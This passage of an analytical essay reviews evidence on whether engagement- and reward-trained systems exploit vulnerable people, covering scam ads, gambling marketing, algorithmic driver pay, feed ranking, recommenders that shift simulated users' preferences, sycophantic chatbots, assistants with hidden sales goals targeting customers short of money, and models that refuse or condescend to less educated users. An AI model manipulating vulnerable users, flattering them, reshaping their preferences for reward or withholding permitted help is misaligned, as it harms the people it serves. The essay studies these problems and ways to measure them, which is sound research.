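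The documents, as Reuters reports them, don't show how much clicking on a suspected scam ad increases the number a user later sees, how many of the people who click lose money, or whether those who click are poor, old or just curious. Meta could measure the increase by ignoring clicks on suspected scams for a random group of users and counting how many more scam ads other users see. Comparing this increase between people in money trouble and people who aren't would show whether the system exploits precarity in particular.

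Meta's treatment of suspected fraudsters may even concentrate the harm. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems are at least 95% certain of fraud. Suspected advertisers below that threshold have to pay more to win an auction. Stone said that this "penalty bid" reduced scam reports and slightly reduced revenue in tests. Suppose such a penalty cuts the casino's score to a quarter in the example above. Someone with a 1 in 3,000 chance of depositing now sees the supermarket's advertisement instead of the casino's. The casino's score for the man chasing his losses falls from 4p to 1p, which is still enough to win. Fewer people see the casino's advertisement, but those who do are the ones most likely to respond. Whether this happens on Meta's platforms depends on details that the company hasn't published.

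### Marketing to a problem gambler

A betting company's revenue from a customer is roughly what the customer loses. If the company trains a model to predict which customers will bring in the most revenue, the model will give high rankings to customers who lose heavily, including some who can't stop gambling.

An English case has come close to examining such marketing. The claimant, RTM, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting and Gaming between 2017 and 2019 and lost large sums. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that he had clicked "accept and close" on a banner about cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize visitors. The company then processed his data and sent him targeted marketing, which he says fed his compulsion. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, reports that the UK's data protection regulator reprimanded the company in September 2024 for placing cookies unlawfully.

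In January 2025, the High Court ruled in RTM's favour. The judge accepted that RTM had taken deliberate actions that indicated consent, but found that his gambling had impaired his autonomy too much for the consent to be valid.

In April 2026, the Court of Appeal set that ruling aside in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026) and held that the test of consent is objective. A company must show that the customer clearly indicated agreement and that the indication was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the customer's mind, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant to this question. The court also rejected an argument, made by both the company and the regulator, that it matters whether the company knew or should have known that its customer was a problem gambler.

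The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) records that RTM received permission for part of a further appeal on 28 September 2026. The issues listed include whether consent has a subjective element.

For now, English data protection law lets a compulsive gambler consent to marketing in the same way as anyone else. Nobody disputes that RTM, a problem gambler, received targeted marketing and lost a lot of money. But the Court of Appeal held that the judge hadn't been entitled to find that the company used cookies to send him personalized marketing. No court has established that a model chose RTM because of his compulsion, or that he would have lost less without the messages.

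The company could answer both questions from its records. They would show what its marketing models predicted, from what information, and who received offers as a result. If the company had withheld some offers at random, as marketers often do to measure whether an offer works, it could also compare how much offers increase losses among people with signs of compulsion, such as repeated deposits in one night, and among other customers.

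### Pay set by algorithm

Precarity makes people more likely to respond to advertising and to accept lower pay. Economists call the lowest pay someone will work for their reservation wage, and people who need money today tend to have a low one.

Suppose a passenger pays £12 for a trip and the platform can offer the driver £6 or £8. A driver with rent due accepts 90% of £6 offers and 95% of £8 offers. The platform keeps an average of £5.40 per offer at £6 and £3.80 at £8, so it earns more by offering £6. A driver with other options accepts only 30% of £6 offers and 80% of £8 offers. The averages for that driver are £1.80 and £3.20, so the platform earns more by offering £8. A system trained to maximize the platform's share would learn to pay the needier driver less for the same trip, if it could tell the two drivers apart.

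The law professor Veena Dubal argues that something like this already happens. Her paper *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) defines the term as paying individual workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using changing formulas that draw on detailed data about behaviour, location, demand and other factors. The definition includes how jobs are assigned, since this also affects hourly earnings. Her account draws on years of fieldwork with drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. In a summary for the research group Equitable Growth, she reports that drivers often compare the system to gambling, where they keep hoping for a high-paying trip while the app gives them just enough rides to keep them on the road.

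Dubal writes that firms may pay workers "as little as the system determines" they will accept, but she qualifies this with "perhaps." The qualification matters because interviews can show how workers experience a pay system but not what it calculates. According to CBS News, she also says that platforms collect data on how much drivers aim to earn and which jobs they tend to accept. A company could estimate a driver's reservation wage from such data, but having the data doesn't prove that it does so.

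In a statement published by the radio station WYSU (2023), Uber denied personalizing fares to individual drivers and said it doesn't consider their acceptance rate, total earnings or trip history when calculating fares. Lyft, its main US competitor, called Dubal's paper biased and said it relied on cherry-picked data.

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of British drivers' records. The researchers analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers, working with an organization that helps gig workers obtain their data. Uber used to pay drivers a fixed percentage of each fare. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in the UK, which sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

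Among the 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after, average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, leaving 93 worse off and 21 better off. Across the whole sample, drivers also spent more time waiting for jobs. Uber's mean share of fares stayed at 25%, in line with its claim that its share has remained stable, but the median rose to 29%, and Uber took a larger share of more expensive fares. Before its other costs, Uber kept 38% more per hour of driving than it did from 2020 to early 2022.

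In these figures, pay fell and became more unequal, but dynamic pricing may not have caused all of the change. Binns and colleagues point out that passenger demand and the number of drivers changed over the same period, and that drivers who volunteer their data may be unusually dissatisfied. Taking more from expensive trips also doesn't necessarily mean taking more from needy drivers. However, the interviews suggest that some drivers had little choice. One said they had agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option".

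It is harder to establish whether the system learns who will accept low pay. The drivers who did better after the change tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered, the opposite of what we would expect if Uber paid drivers less for being willing to accept jobs. However, drivers who accept more jobs also spend less time waiting, which raises their hourly pay.

A preliminary American study points the other way. *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026) found that earnings per trip fell after Uber moved to algorithmic pay in 2022, most of all for drivers who rejected fewer offers. Kala interprets this as consistent with an algorithm that learns drivers' reservation wages from the offers they accept and refuse. But the change also reduced waiting times and passengers' fares.

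Another explanation doesn't require the algorithm to know anything about individual drivers. Suppose Uber used to pay everyone £8 for a certain trip and now offers £5 or £9 at random. A driver who accepts everything now averages £7, which is £1 less than before, while one who refuses the £5 offers averages £9, which is £1 more, although both receive the same offers. Records of completed trips alone can't fully rule this out, because they don't include the offers that drivers refused.

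Binns and colleagues quote Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, telling investors in February 2024 that the company's focus was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on drivers' preferences and behaviour. His statement gives critics some support. It could mean sending long trips to drivers who like them, and it may be compatible with Uber's denial if the company personalizes which trips drivers see but not what each trip pays. That would still be wage discrimination in Dubal's broad sense.

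Researchers can settle such questions with a platform's internal data. For *Driving the Drivers*, Chen, Luo and Yuan (2023) obtained transaction records from a large ride-hailing company in Asia. The company gave priority to drivers who worked long hours, especially when it wanted more drivers on the road, and those drivers earned 8% more per hour than others. The researchers used the records to rule out other explanations, such as faster driving or better knowledge of the routes. The company had designed the rule and told drivers how it worked. The rule favoured people who worked the most, who may well include those who most need the money, but it penalized anyone who could work only a few hours.

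To check whether Uber offers drivers who have accepted low pay in the past less than other drivers for the same trip at the same time, researchers would need a record of every offer, including refused ones, and the information the system used to set it. To connect lower offers to precarity, they would also need to know about drivers' savings or debts, since some people accept every job just because they enjoy driving.

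### Language models and people short of money

There is little direct evidence about language models. None of the experiments on ad-writing, simulated gamblers or investment choices tested whether training a model on the reactions of real people who are short of money makes it treat such people worse.

A chatbot would have to infer less than an advertising system to identify financially vulnerable users, because users often describe their finances in plain words. A company that rewarded a shopping or banking assistant for completed sales could test whether the assistant had learned to exploit these users. It could ask the assistant the same question with and without a remark about overdue rent, before and after training, and see whether the remark made it more likely to recommend an expensive loan.

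## Status anxiety: feeds ranked for engagement

Status anxiety is worry about one's standing relative to others. It includes social comparison, where people measure their looks, friendships or success against someone else's, and fear of missing out, the worry that others are enjoying or learning something without them. People with this anxiety may respond to a system by looking longer at a photo or opening an app again. These are smaller concessions than people short of money may make when they accept offers they would otherwise refuse, but they may happen many times a day.

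Most people feel both at times, and comparison can be useful, as when a runner trains harder after seeing a friend's times. Comparison becomes a vulnerability when it keeps people looking at posts they would, on reflection, rather not have seen.

### How a ranking model can profit from it

Social media companies use ranking models to decide which posts appear at the top of each person's feed. In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of reaction to a tweet, including replies, retweets and lingering for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A ranker then has to combine its predictions into one score. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, give Pinterest's formula:

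score of a post = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight that the company gives to that reaction.

In an invented example, a feed scores each post by adding the viewer's probability of liking it to four times the probability of viewing it for at least a minute. Most pupils at a school have a 10% chance of liking a funny video and a 5% chance of viewing it for a minute, so it scores 0.30. Photos of a classmate's party score 0.21, because the chances are 5% and 4%. A girl who wasn't invited is just as unlikely to like the photos, but she has a 20% chance of viewing them for a minute. For her they score 0.85 and go to the top of the feed. This ranking resembles ad delivery without the bids, and the system doesn't need to represent why she is looking.

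Pinterest also rewards posts for what users do afterwards. In live tests, rewarding posts that led to further downloads and screenshots raised weekly users by 0.1%. Penalizing pictures that people opened and left almost at once increased total time spent by 0.35%. Users also hid and reported fewer posts, so part of the gain probably came from better service. But Pinterest's main measure, the "successful session", requires only one action, such as a search, a save or opening a picture, so it also counts a session in which a teenager opens twenty pictures of people she thinks look better than she does.

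### When people stay longer and get less from it

Even a company that wants its users to be happy can fail them if it can see only how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest keeps eating them, though the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

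In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. Every item in the feed has a probability p of hooking the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise, the considered side chooses whether to stay. While it is still interested, it gets an average value v from each item, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. If the user opens the app at all, then on average

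items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted to see. The second covers the items that follow, when the considered side wants to stop but the impulsive side keeps scrolling. The considered side can foresee this, and it doesn't open the app if the net value would be negative.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 90%. The table shows what happens as the company chooses items that are better at hooking people but no more valuable.

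| Chance that an item hooks the user | Items viewed per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 83% | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The company sees visits getting longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only hooking power changes, the longest visits are always worth nothing to the user. Visits would also last 15 items if the company removed the hooks and raised q to about 93% by showing things that stay interesting for longer, but those visits would be worth 7.5 to the user. The company can't distinguish the two cases from session length alone.

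Hooks are not always bad, because what grabs people may also please them. If v rises by 0.04 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a hook, the net value of a visit increases from 5 to 6 as that chance goes from zero to 50%, then falls to zero at about 90%.

The model is a theory of self-control and doesn't include status. The party photos fit it well enough, since the girl may start comparing herself with the guests before deciding whether she wants to. But a real teenager may be much worse than the model's user at foreseeing the downsides of a visit.

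### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the team gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. The most recent tweets already reflected whom people had chosen to follow, so any difference between the two sets came from the ranking.

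The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| What participants reported | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger they felt | +0.27 |
| Anxiety they felt | +0.12 |
| Happiness they felt | +0.12 |
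| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

The engagement ranking made readers feel more of every emotion measured. The team had expected it to make them happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring people back. Readers wanted the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed, although Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. For tweets in general, they slightly preferred the engagement ranking, as one would expect if it mostly served them well.

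The team also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, by picking the ten tweets each person most wanted from the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry than Twitter's. It was also less hostile, mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Many readers apparently endorse hostility towards their opponents. Such tweets may be bad for politics, but they don't exploit a reader who approves of them on reflection. No one used the simulated feed, and it was drawn from too few tweets to show what a platform could achieve by ranking everything this way.

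There is better evidence that ranking rewards outrage than that it rewards status anxiety. Milli and colleagues cite a theory by Brady and colleagues that people are inclined to focus on prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional content, and that ranking algorithms exploit this tendency. Milli and colleagues' survey covered emotions and group hostility but not prestige. It asked whether a tweet made people anxious, but not whether it made them feel inferior or left out.

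### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

The model of impulsive and considered preferences assumes that the user can always do something else of fixed value, W. Fear of missing out changes this assumption, because time away from a platform may be worth less when all of someone's friends are on it. In the numerical example, if W falls from 1 to 0.5, the company can stretch visits to 30 items, instead of 15, before the user stays away.

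In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied more than 1,000 US college students. They first asked active users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, which would normally suggest that the platforms make people much better off.

Next, they asked students to suppose that the researchers were also paying all the other participants at their university to deactivate their accounts. The averages fell to $39 and $37. Finally, students chose whether all the participants, themselves included, should deactivate. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for this. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 and Instagram users $6.

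When asked why they still used the platforms, students most often described a fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues call this situation a trap, because each person is better off staying as long as the others stay, even though many would prefer that nobody used the product. People can be caught in this trap without having weak self-control. The preference that nobody used the product also doesn't seem to reflect a general dislike of phones, since students placed a clearly positive value on navigation apps when asked the same questions about them.

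Only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. The mass deactivation never happened because the team didn't recruit the required two thirds of students at any university. Students in the Instagram survey had put the chance of it happening at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less.

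We can learn little about ranking from the results, since people could also fear missing out on a chronological feed. But they show that people can keep using a product they would collectively pay to be rid of, so continued use is poor evidence that it benefits them. The economists also point out that companies have an incentive to make non-users worse off. A system rewarded for return visits could respond to the same incentive, for example by learning to send notifications about what friends have been doing.

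### Instagram, body image and the courts

The best-known evidence on social comparison comes from leaked internal research at Meta, then called Facebook, which the Wall Street Journal reported on in September 2021. According to one slide, Instagram made body-image problems worse for a third of teenage girls. *Teen Girls Body Images Worsened, Instagram Internal Research Shows* (99.5 QYK, 2021) notes that this figure covered only teenagers who already had such problems. More than 40% of teenagers who reported feeling unattractive said the feeling had begun on Instagram. The research also found more social comparison on Instagram than on TikTok, which centres on performance, or Snapchat, whose joke filters keep attention on the face.

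In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Meta's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), accused the newspaper of mischaracterizing the work, and the company released two of the slide decks with comments. In one comment, Facebook says the results reflect participants' own perceptions and the method can't support causal claims. The campaign group Fairplay denies that anyone misrepresented the research, although one leaked study it summarizes is described as "exploratory" in its title.

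Meta is right about causation. A girl who feels bad about her body may look at more pictures of bodies, and she can't know how she would have felt without Instagram. The company's general defence, in Instagram's *Using research to improve your experience*, is that the evidence on wellbeing is mixed, and that how people use social media and their state of mind at the time seem to matter most. But if so, the same feed could be harmless to most teenagers and bad for those already anxious about their looks.

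The leaked findings are about harm, and they don't show whether girls who compared themselves with others spent longer on the posts that hurt them. A ranking model rewarded for engagement could learn from their anxiety only if they did.

The court cases of 2026 haven't filled that gap. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). The jury blamed the companies for her depression and anxiety. She had also claimed that using the platforms contributed to body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance (CBS News, *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*,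 July 2026).

Most of the later cases ended without a verdict. In August, Meta settled claims by 47 states by agreeing to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection, when Meta and then Snap settled with two teenagers. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the teenagers had blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

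Autoplay and infinite scroll keep people watching whatever the feed contains, so evidence that these features are harmful would not show that the ranking exploits status anxiety. Evidence about Meta's priorities is more relevant. *Meta evitó activar por defecto una protección para adolescentes en Instagram* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the company declined to turn on Instagram's "Take a break" reminder for teenagers by default because it didn't want to hurt "key metrics". A company that chooses features this way can favour ones that exploit a weakness, even if its ranking model never learns to exploit it.

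### Whether feeds find anxieties or produce them

Some teenagers said they began to feel unattractive on Instagram, so a feed may also create the anxiety it exploits. A system rewarded only for the next reaction has no direct incentive to change its users, but the way engineers train it can introduce one.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines systems that improve their results by changing the people or data they will encounter next. In one test, a program could take a larger reward now, but doing so reduced its reward at the next step. A program maximizing only immediate reward should have taken the larger one. But when an outer process repeatedly compared several copies and kept the better performers, the programs sometimes learned to give up immediate reward for later reward. In a toy model of content recommendation, systems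 with a strong outer process became more accurate by changing their simulated users. Companies may be running a slow version of this process when they compare ranking models in live tests lasting weeks and keep the one with the most returning users.

Other simulations gave the system an explicit reason to plan ahead. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh trained a recommender of political posts to maximize engagement over many steps. It learned to polarize simulated users with its early recommendations, which made later clicks easier to get. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found that recommenders trained over long horizons had an incentive to shift simulated users towards tastes easier to satisfy, and that penalizing such shifts reduced the problem.

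In all three studies, the researchers decided how the simulated users would change. The results therefore show what a system could learn if people can be changed in these ways, but they don't measure how easily a feed can change a real person. None of the studies simulated status anxiety.

Pinterest already rewards something similar in real users. During training, it gives double weight to posts that users engage with outside their established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Wang and colleagues present this as helping people find new uses for Pinterest, but the reward would be the same for a harmless new interest, such as baking, as for a new interest in cosmetic surgery. It would also be the same whether Pinterest had created the interest or the user already had it and Pinterest hadn't detected it.

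### Small averages and null results

Large studies have not found that social media makes the average young person much worse off. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed three large surveys and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing. *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) reports that evidence that the apps harm most adolescents is still unclear.

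These results, like the small average effects in the persuasion experiments, are consistent with a badly affected minority, but they are not evidence that one exists.

Guess and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms over up to three months and found no significant change in how hostile people felt towards the other political side. So the worse feelings that Twitter users reported straight after reading a tweet may not last.

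Such experiments change the feeds of a few people while everyone else posts as before, a limitation that matters particularly for status. If ranking rewards enviable holiday photos, people learn to post more of them, and those photos also fill the chronological feeds of the comparison group. Comparing the two feeds would then miss much of the effect.

Australia's ban on social media for younger teenagers applies to a whole age group, which brings it closer to the mass deactivation that Bursztyn and colleagues asked students to imagine. If fear of missing out keeps many teenagers on these platforms, they should miss the platforms less when their friends lose access too, provided the ban actually keeps teenagers off.

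## Measuring exploitation without mistaking good service for it

A low average rate of harmful replies can conceal serious harm to a small group of users. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are susceptible and get harmful replies 90% of the time, while everyone else gets them 1% of the time. The overall rate is 2.8%, which a company might attribute to ordinary mistakes. Splitting the results by group reveals the 90% rate among susceptible users, who receive about two thirds of all the harmful replies.

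A split like this doesn't establish exploitation, because people in trouble also ask harder questions. Before developers can penalize exploitation in a reward, they have to show that the system treats susceptible people worse, that the bad reply earns more reward because those people are susceptible, and that those people would reject it on reflection.

A measure of worse treatment has to compare replies before and after training, as well as between groups of users. If training raises the rate of harmful replies from 5% to 30% for everybody, as a threshold shift might, the gap between groups stays at zero.

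Engineers should also test the reward separately. They could have the reward model score a harmful reply and a helpful one, both with and without a sign of the user's vulnerability in the conversation. Suppose recommending an expensive loan scores 0.5 points more than debt advice when the user mentions overdue rent, but 0.1 points less when she doesn't. Mentioning the rent then raises the loan recommendation's score by 0.6 points relative to debt advice.

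### Matched requests

The simplest way to isolate the effect of a weakness is to send a system the same request twice, changing only the words that reveal the weakness. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models playing companies' customer assistants. In one example, an airline customer asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The customer adds "Money is extremely tight for me right now" in one version and says that money isn't an issue in the other. In some runs, hidden instructions told the assistant to promote the option it would not otherwise recommend, which here was the voucher.

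The team counted how often each assistant used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option, and calculated

targeting effect = (rise caused by the hidden goal for vulnerable customers) − (rise for the matched customers)

The subtraction removes any pushiness that both customers get equally. Across the nine open models, the effect was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money, 6.7 for anxious ones and −3.4 for those who said they didn't understand the subject. These assistants were following an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that they learned the behaviour from a reward. But developers could use the same formula to compare a model before and after training on users' reactions.

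A model that answers two matched prompts differently can also be giving good service. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, had instructions to sell seat selection but advised a customer who was short of money not to buy it. The sentence that differs between the prompts may also change the facts as well as the mood. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) pairs "Everyone at the meeting disliked my idea. I could tell" with a neutral version in which people were quiet. A model could have good reason to answer these differently, and the paper warns that such variants don't establish a failure on their own.

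A model may also react to any personal detail, even one that reveals no weakness, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the profile of a very different person as well.

The same reply can exploit one customer and be harmless to another, so replies are hard to judge on their own. When Jiang and colleagues kept replies the same but reversed what the customer had disclosed, the verdict on whether they were exploitative changed for 4,226 of them. On these, a detector given only the reply did no better than guessing, while one also given the customer's message was right 96% of the time.

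Language models without special training were poor at separating exploitation from ordinary sales talk, with at most 62% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%. A detector trained for the task reached 83%, but it missed more of the exploitation aimed at vulnerable customers, possibly because comforting someone and pressuring them involve many of the same words. Such errors shrink the measured gap between vulnerable customers and others. If the true rates are 20% and 10%, and a detector misses a quarter of the cases in the vulnerable group and a tenth in the other, the measured rates are 15% and 9%.

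It is also hard to tell from conversations alone why a system behaves as it does. The detectors could still recognize exploitation when the assistants were told to hide their goal. But on commercial models they could hardly tell whether a sales push came from the company's instructions, scoring 53% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Including hidden goals in the detectors' training raised the score to 84%. Tracing a behaviour to a reward will probably require the company's own records.

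### The gap between groups

Eshuijs and colleagues used a language model as a judge to measure the gap between susceptible and other users. The judge agreed with three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, but it rated harmful advice as milder than they did. The gap is therefore better for tracking change than for estimating how much harm a system does.

The researchers had created the users, so they knew who was susceptible. A company has to guess, and wrong guesses hide the problem. If a company's method flagged half of the susceptible users of the chatbot with rates of 90% and 1%, and mistakenly flagged 5% of the others, the measured rates would be 16% among flagged users and 2% among the rest. The company could instead count harmful replies for each user. This would reveal a few people with nine harmful conversations out of ten without any guess about who is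 vulnerable, although it wouldn't explain why the system treats them badly.

Giving everyone the same answers can leave vulnerable users less safe than others. In *Safe for Whom?* by Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about health and money without any information about the user. A language-model judge rated the answers about 5 out of 7 for safety. Given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, with problems such as heavy debt and isolation, the judge rated the same answers about 3.

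Models that know nothing about a user can't target that user, so a gap in harm isn't necessarily exploitation. The team also didn't compare the judge's ratings with those of experts, and the judge may give almost any advice a lower rating when its input describes the user's troubles.

### Cases with an independent verdict

Researchers can avoid guessing who is vulnerable by using cases that other people have already judged, such as the Reddit posts with verdicts that Zhang and colleagues used. In one version, the poster asks for honesty, which helps answer the objection that people only wanted comfort. A chatbot that still tells this poster they did nothing wrong is ignoring what they asked for.

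The main danger is mistaking warmth for endorsement. Under an existing measure of validation, 73 to 92% of replies that were warm but also pointed out the poster's fault counted as validating, at least for the Qwen models that made up most of the experiment. A company that relied on this measure could make its chatbot less warm and think it had removed the flattery. Zhang and colleagues' stricter definition of endorsement avoids most of this error, since their judges wrongly counted only 7 of 52 warm but candid replies as endorsements.

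Chatbot responses can be checked against an independent judgment for only a small part of what people discuss with them. Reddit readers who judge a quarrel hear only one side, and the majority can be wrong. Medical guidelines and checkable facts are more reliable, but they aren't enough to determine whether a widow should spend another evening with a companion app.

Requests for honesty can mislead too. The user who thinks everyone disliked the idea also says "Please do not give me fake reassurance", and the reply fails by agreeing too confidently that everyone did. Because harsh answers can be sycophantic, a good test includes people for whom the truth is kinder than they expect.

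### Asking people later

None of these tests measures what users would think of a reply once they knew its consequences, and users' immediate ratings are a poor substitute. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated the strongly sycophantic version of an AI as more respectful than the objective version, by 4.47 to 3.66 on a five-point scale.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People who used a sycophantic AI consistently rated their conversations with it as more helpful than people who used a neutral one did. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people. The researchers had classed the satisfaction measure as exploratory.

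Participants in that study would struggle to notice the effect, because they can't know how satisfying their friendships would have felt if they had used a different chatbot. Researchers can detect this kind of harm by comparing randomly assigned groups, but not by asking people about their regrets.

People may also fail to recognize more obvious harm. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden objective multiplied participants' odds of choosing the worse option by five to eight, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

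Researchers therefore have to tell people what the system was doing before asking for a considered judgement. But someone who hears the word "manipulated" may reject an exchange that did them good. A fairer test would show people the reply they received and an alternative, without saying which is which, explain the likely consequences of each, and ask which they would have wanted.

Follow-up is also slow and loses participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 answered again about a year later. The study corrected statistically for the dropouts, but any such correction depends on assumptions about people who didn't answer. Following up after a few days loses fewer people but may be too early to detect the consequences.

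### Who decides that a preference is a weakness

Someone who enjoys flattery, gambling or long evenings with a companion app may resent a researcher calling this a weakness. Xu and colleagues argue that labelling a person vulnerable stigmatizes them and gives others an excuse to override what that person says they need.

Measuring how a system behaves doesn't by itself restrict anybody. If the standard is considered judgement, the person affected decides whether the system exploited them, but developers still have to decide what counts as that person's judgement.

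Evaluators could use what the person thinks later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls this "reflective endorsement" and defines it as how far someone still supports a course of events, judged by their preferences at the end of a chosen period. The result depends on the period. A gambler may regret a bet on Monday but be glad of it after a win in June, and by then the system may have changed what he wants. The paper acknowledges that deciding how to elicit these judgements also involves value choices.

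Goals that people disclose in advance, such as "I'm trying to cut down", are available sooner, and using them respects people's autonomy. But many people never state a goal, and those who do may rightly change their minds. A stated goal can also express the vulnerability itself, as when someone with anorexia asks for help losing weight. Measured against disclosed goals, the chatbot that Zhang and colleagues trained to see users' goals would count as serving users very well when it endorsed nearly everyone who wanted validation.

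Outside standards of harm, such as clinical guidelines, can protect people whose judgement is impaired, for instance by a delusion, but they are also the most paternalistic choice. A rule that free casino bets are harmful would apply both to a man who happily spends £20 a month on gambling and to one who has gambled away his rent money.

For most adults, the best standard seems to be their own later judgement, with the goals they disclosed as early evidence of it. Outside standards are easier to justify when the harm is severe or the person can't judge. When the standards give different results, reporting each one is more informative than merging them into one score.

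### Colder and poorer help

A company could also lower its measured exploitation by giving vulnerable people less help. Xu and colleagues point out that a colder system isn't safer, because people in distress can be harmed when nobody seems to believe them, and may turn to less regulated apps.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, found that some models gave certain groups worse answers. They compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography placed before them. In one test, paired biographies used similar language and differed only in education. The table shows the percentage of science questions answered correctly.

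| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian. Llama's results are harder to interpret, because any biography lowered its accuracy and the more educated American got worse answers than the less educated one.

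Across the main experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when no user biography was given. It declined to tell one such user when ovulation usually occurs and suggested a subject closer to his interests, such as fishing. The team examined refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less educated users.

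The biographies were caricatures, as the team acknowledges, and the models are now old. A later study, *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026), tested a related question without biographies. The researchers had a model translate real Chinese requests into more and less fluent English, then gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models. Answers scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale for each point that an aspect of fluency improved on a four-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. The disadvantage for less fluent requests largely persisted when the researchers compared requests with similar meanings, although better grammar was then associated with slightly worse answers. Some of the disadvantage may reflect unclear requests.

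Models can give worse help without being rewarded for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture, a difference it links to training data. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, though they didn't test it, that human ratings may contribute to worse help, because raters who know little about a subject tend to reward answers that confirm what they already believe. If so, a model could earn reward by giving less educated people less accurate answers, which would exploit their lack of knowledge.

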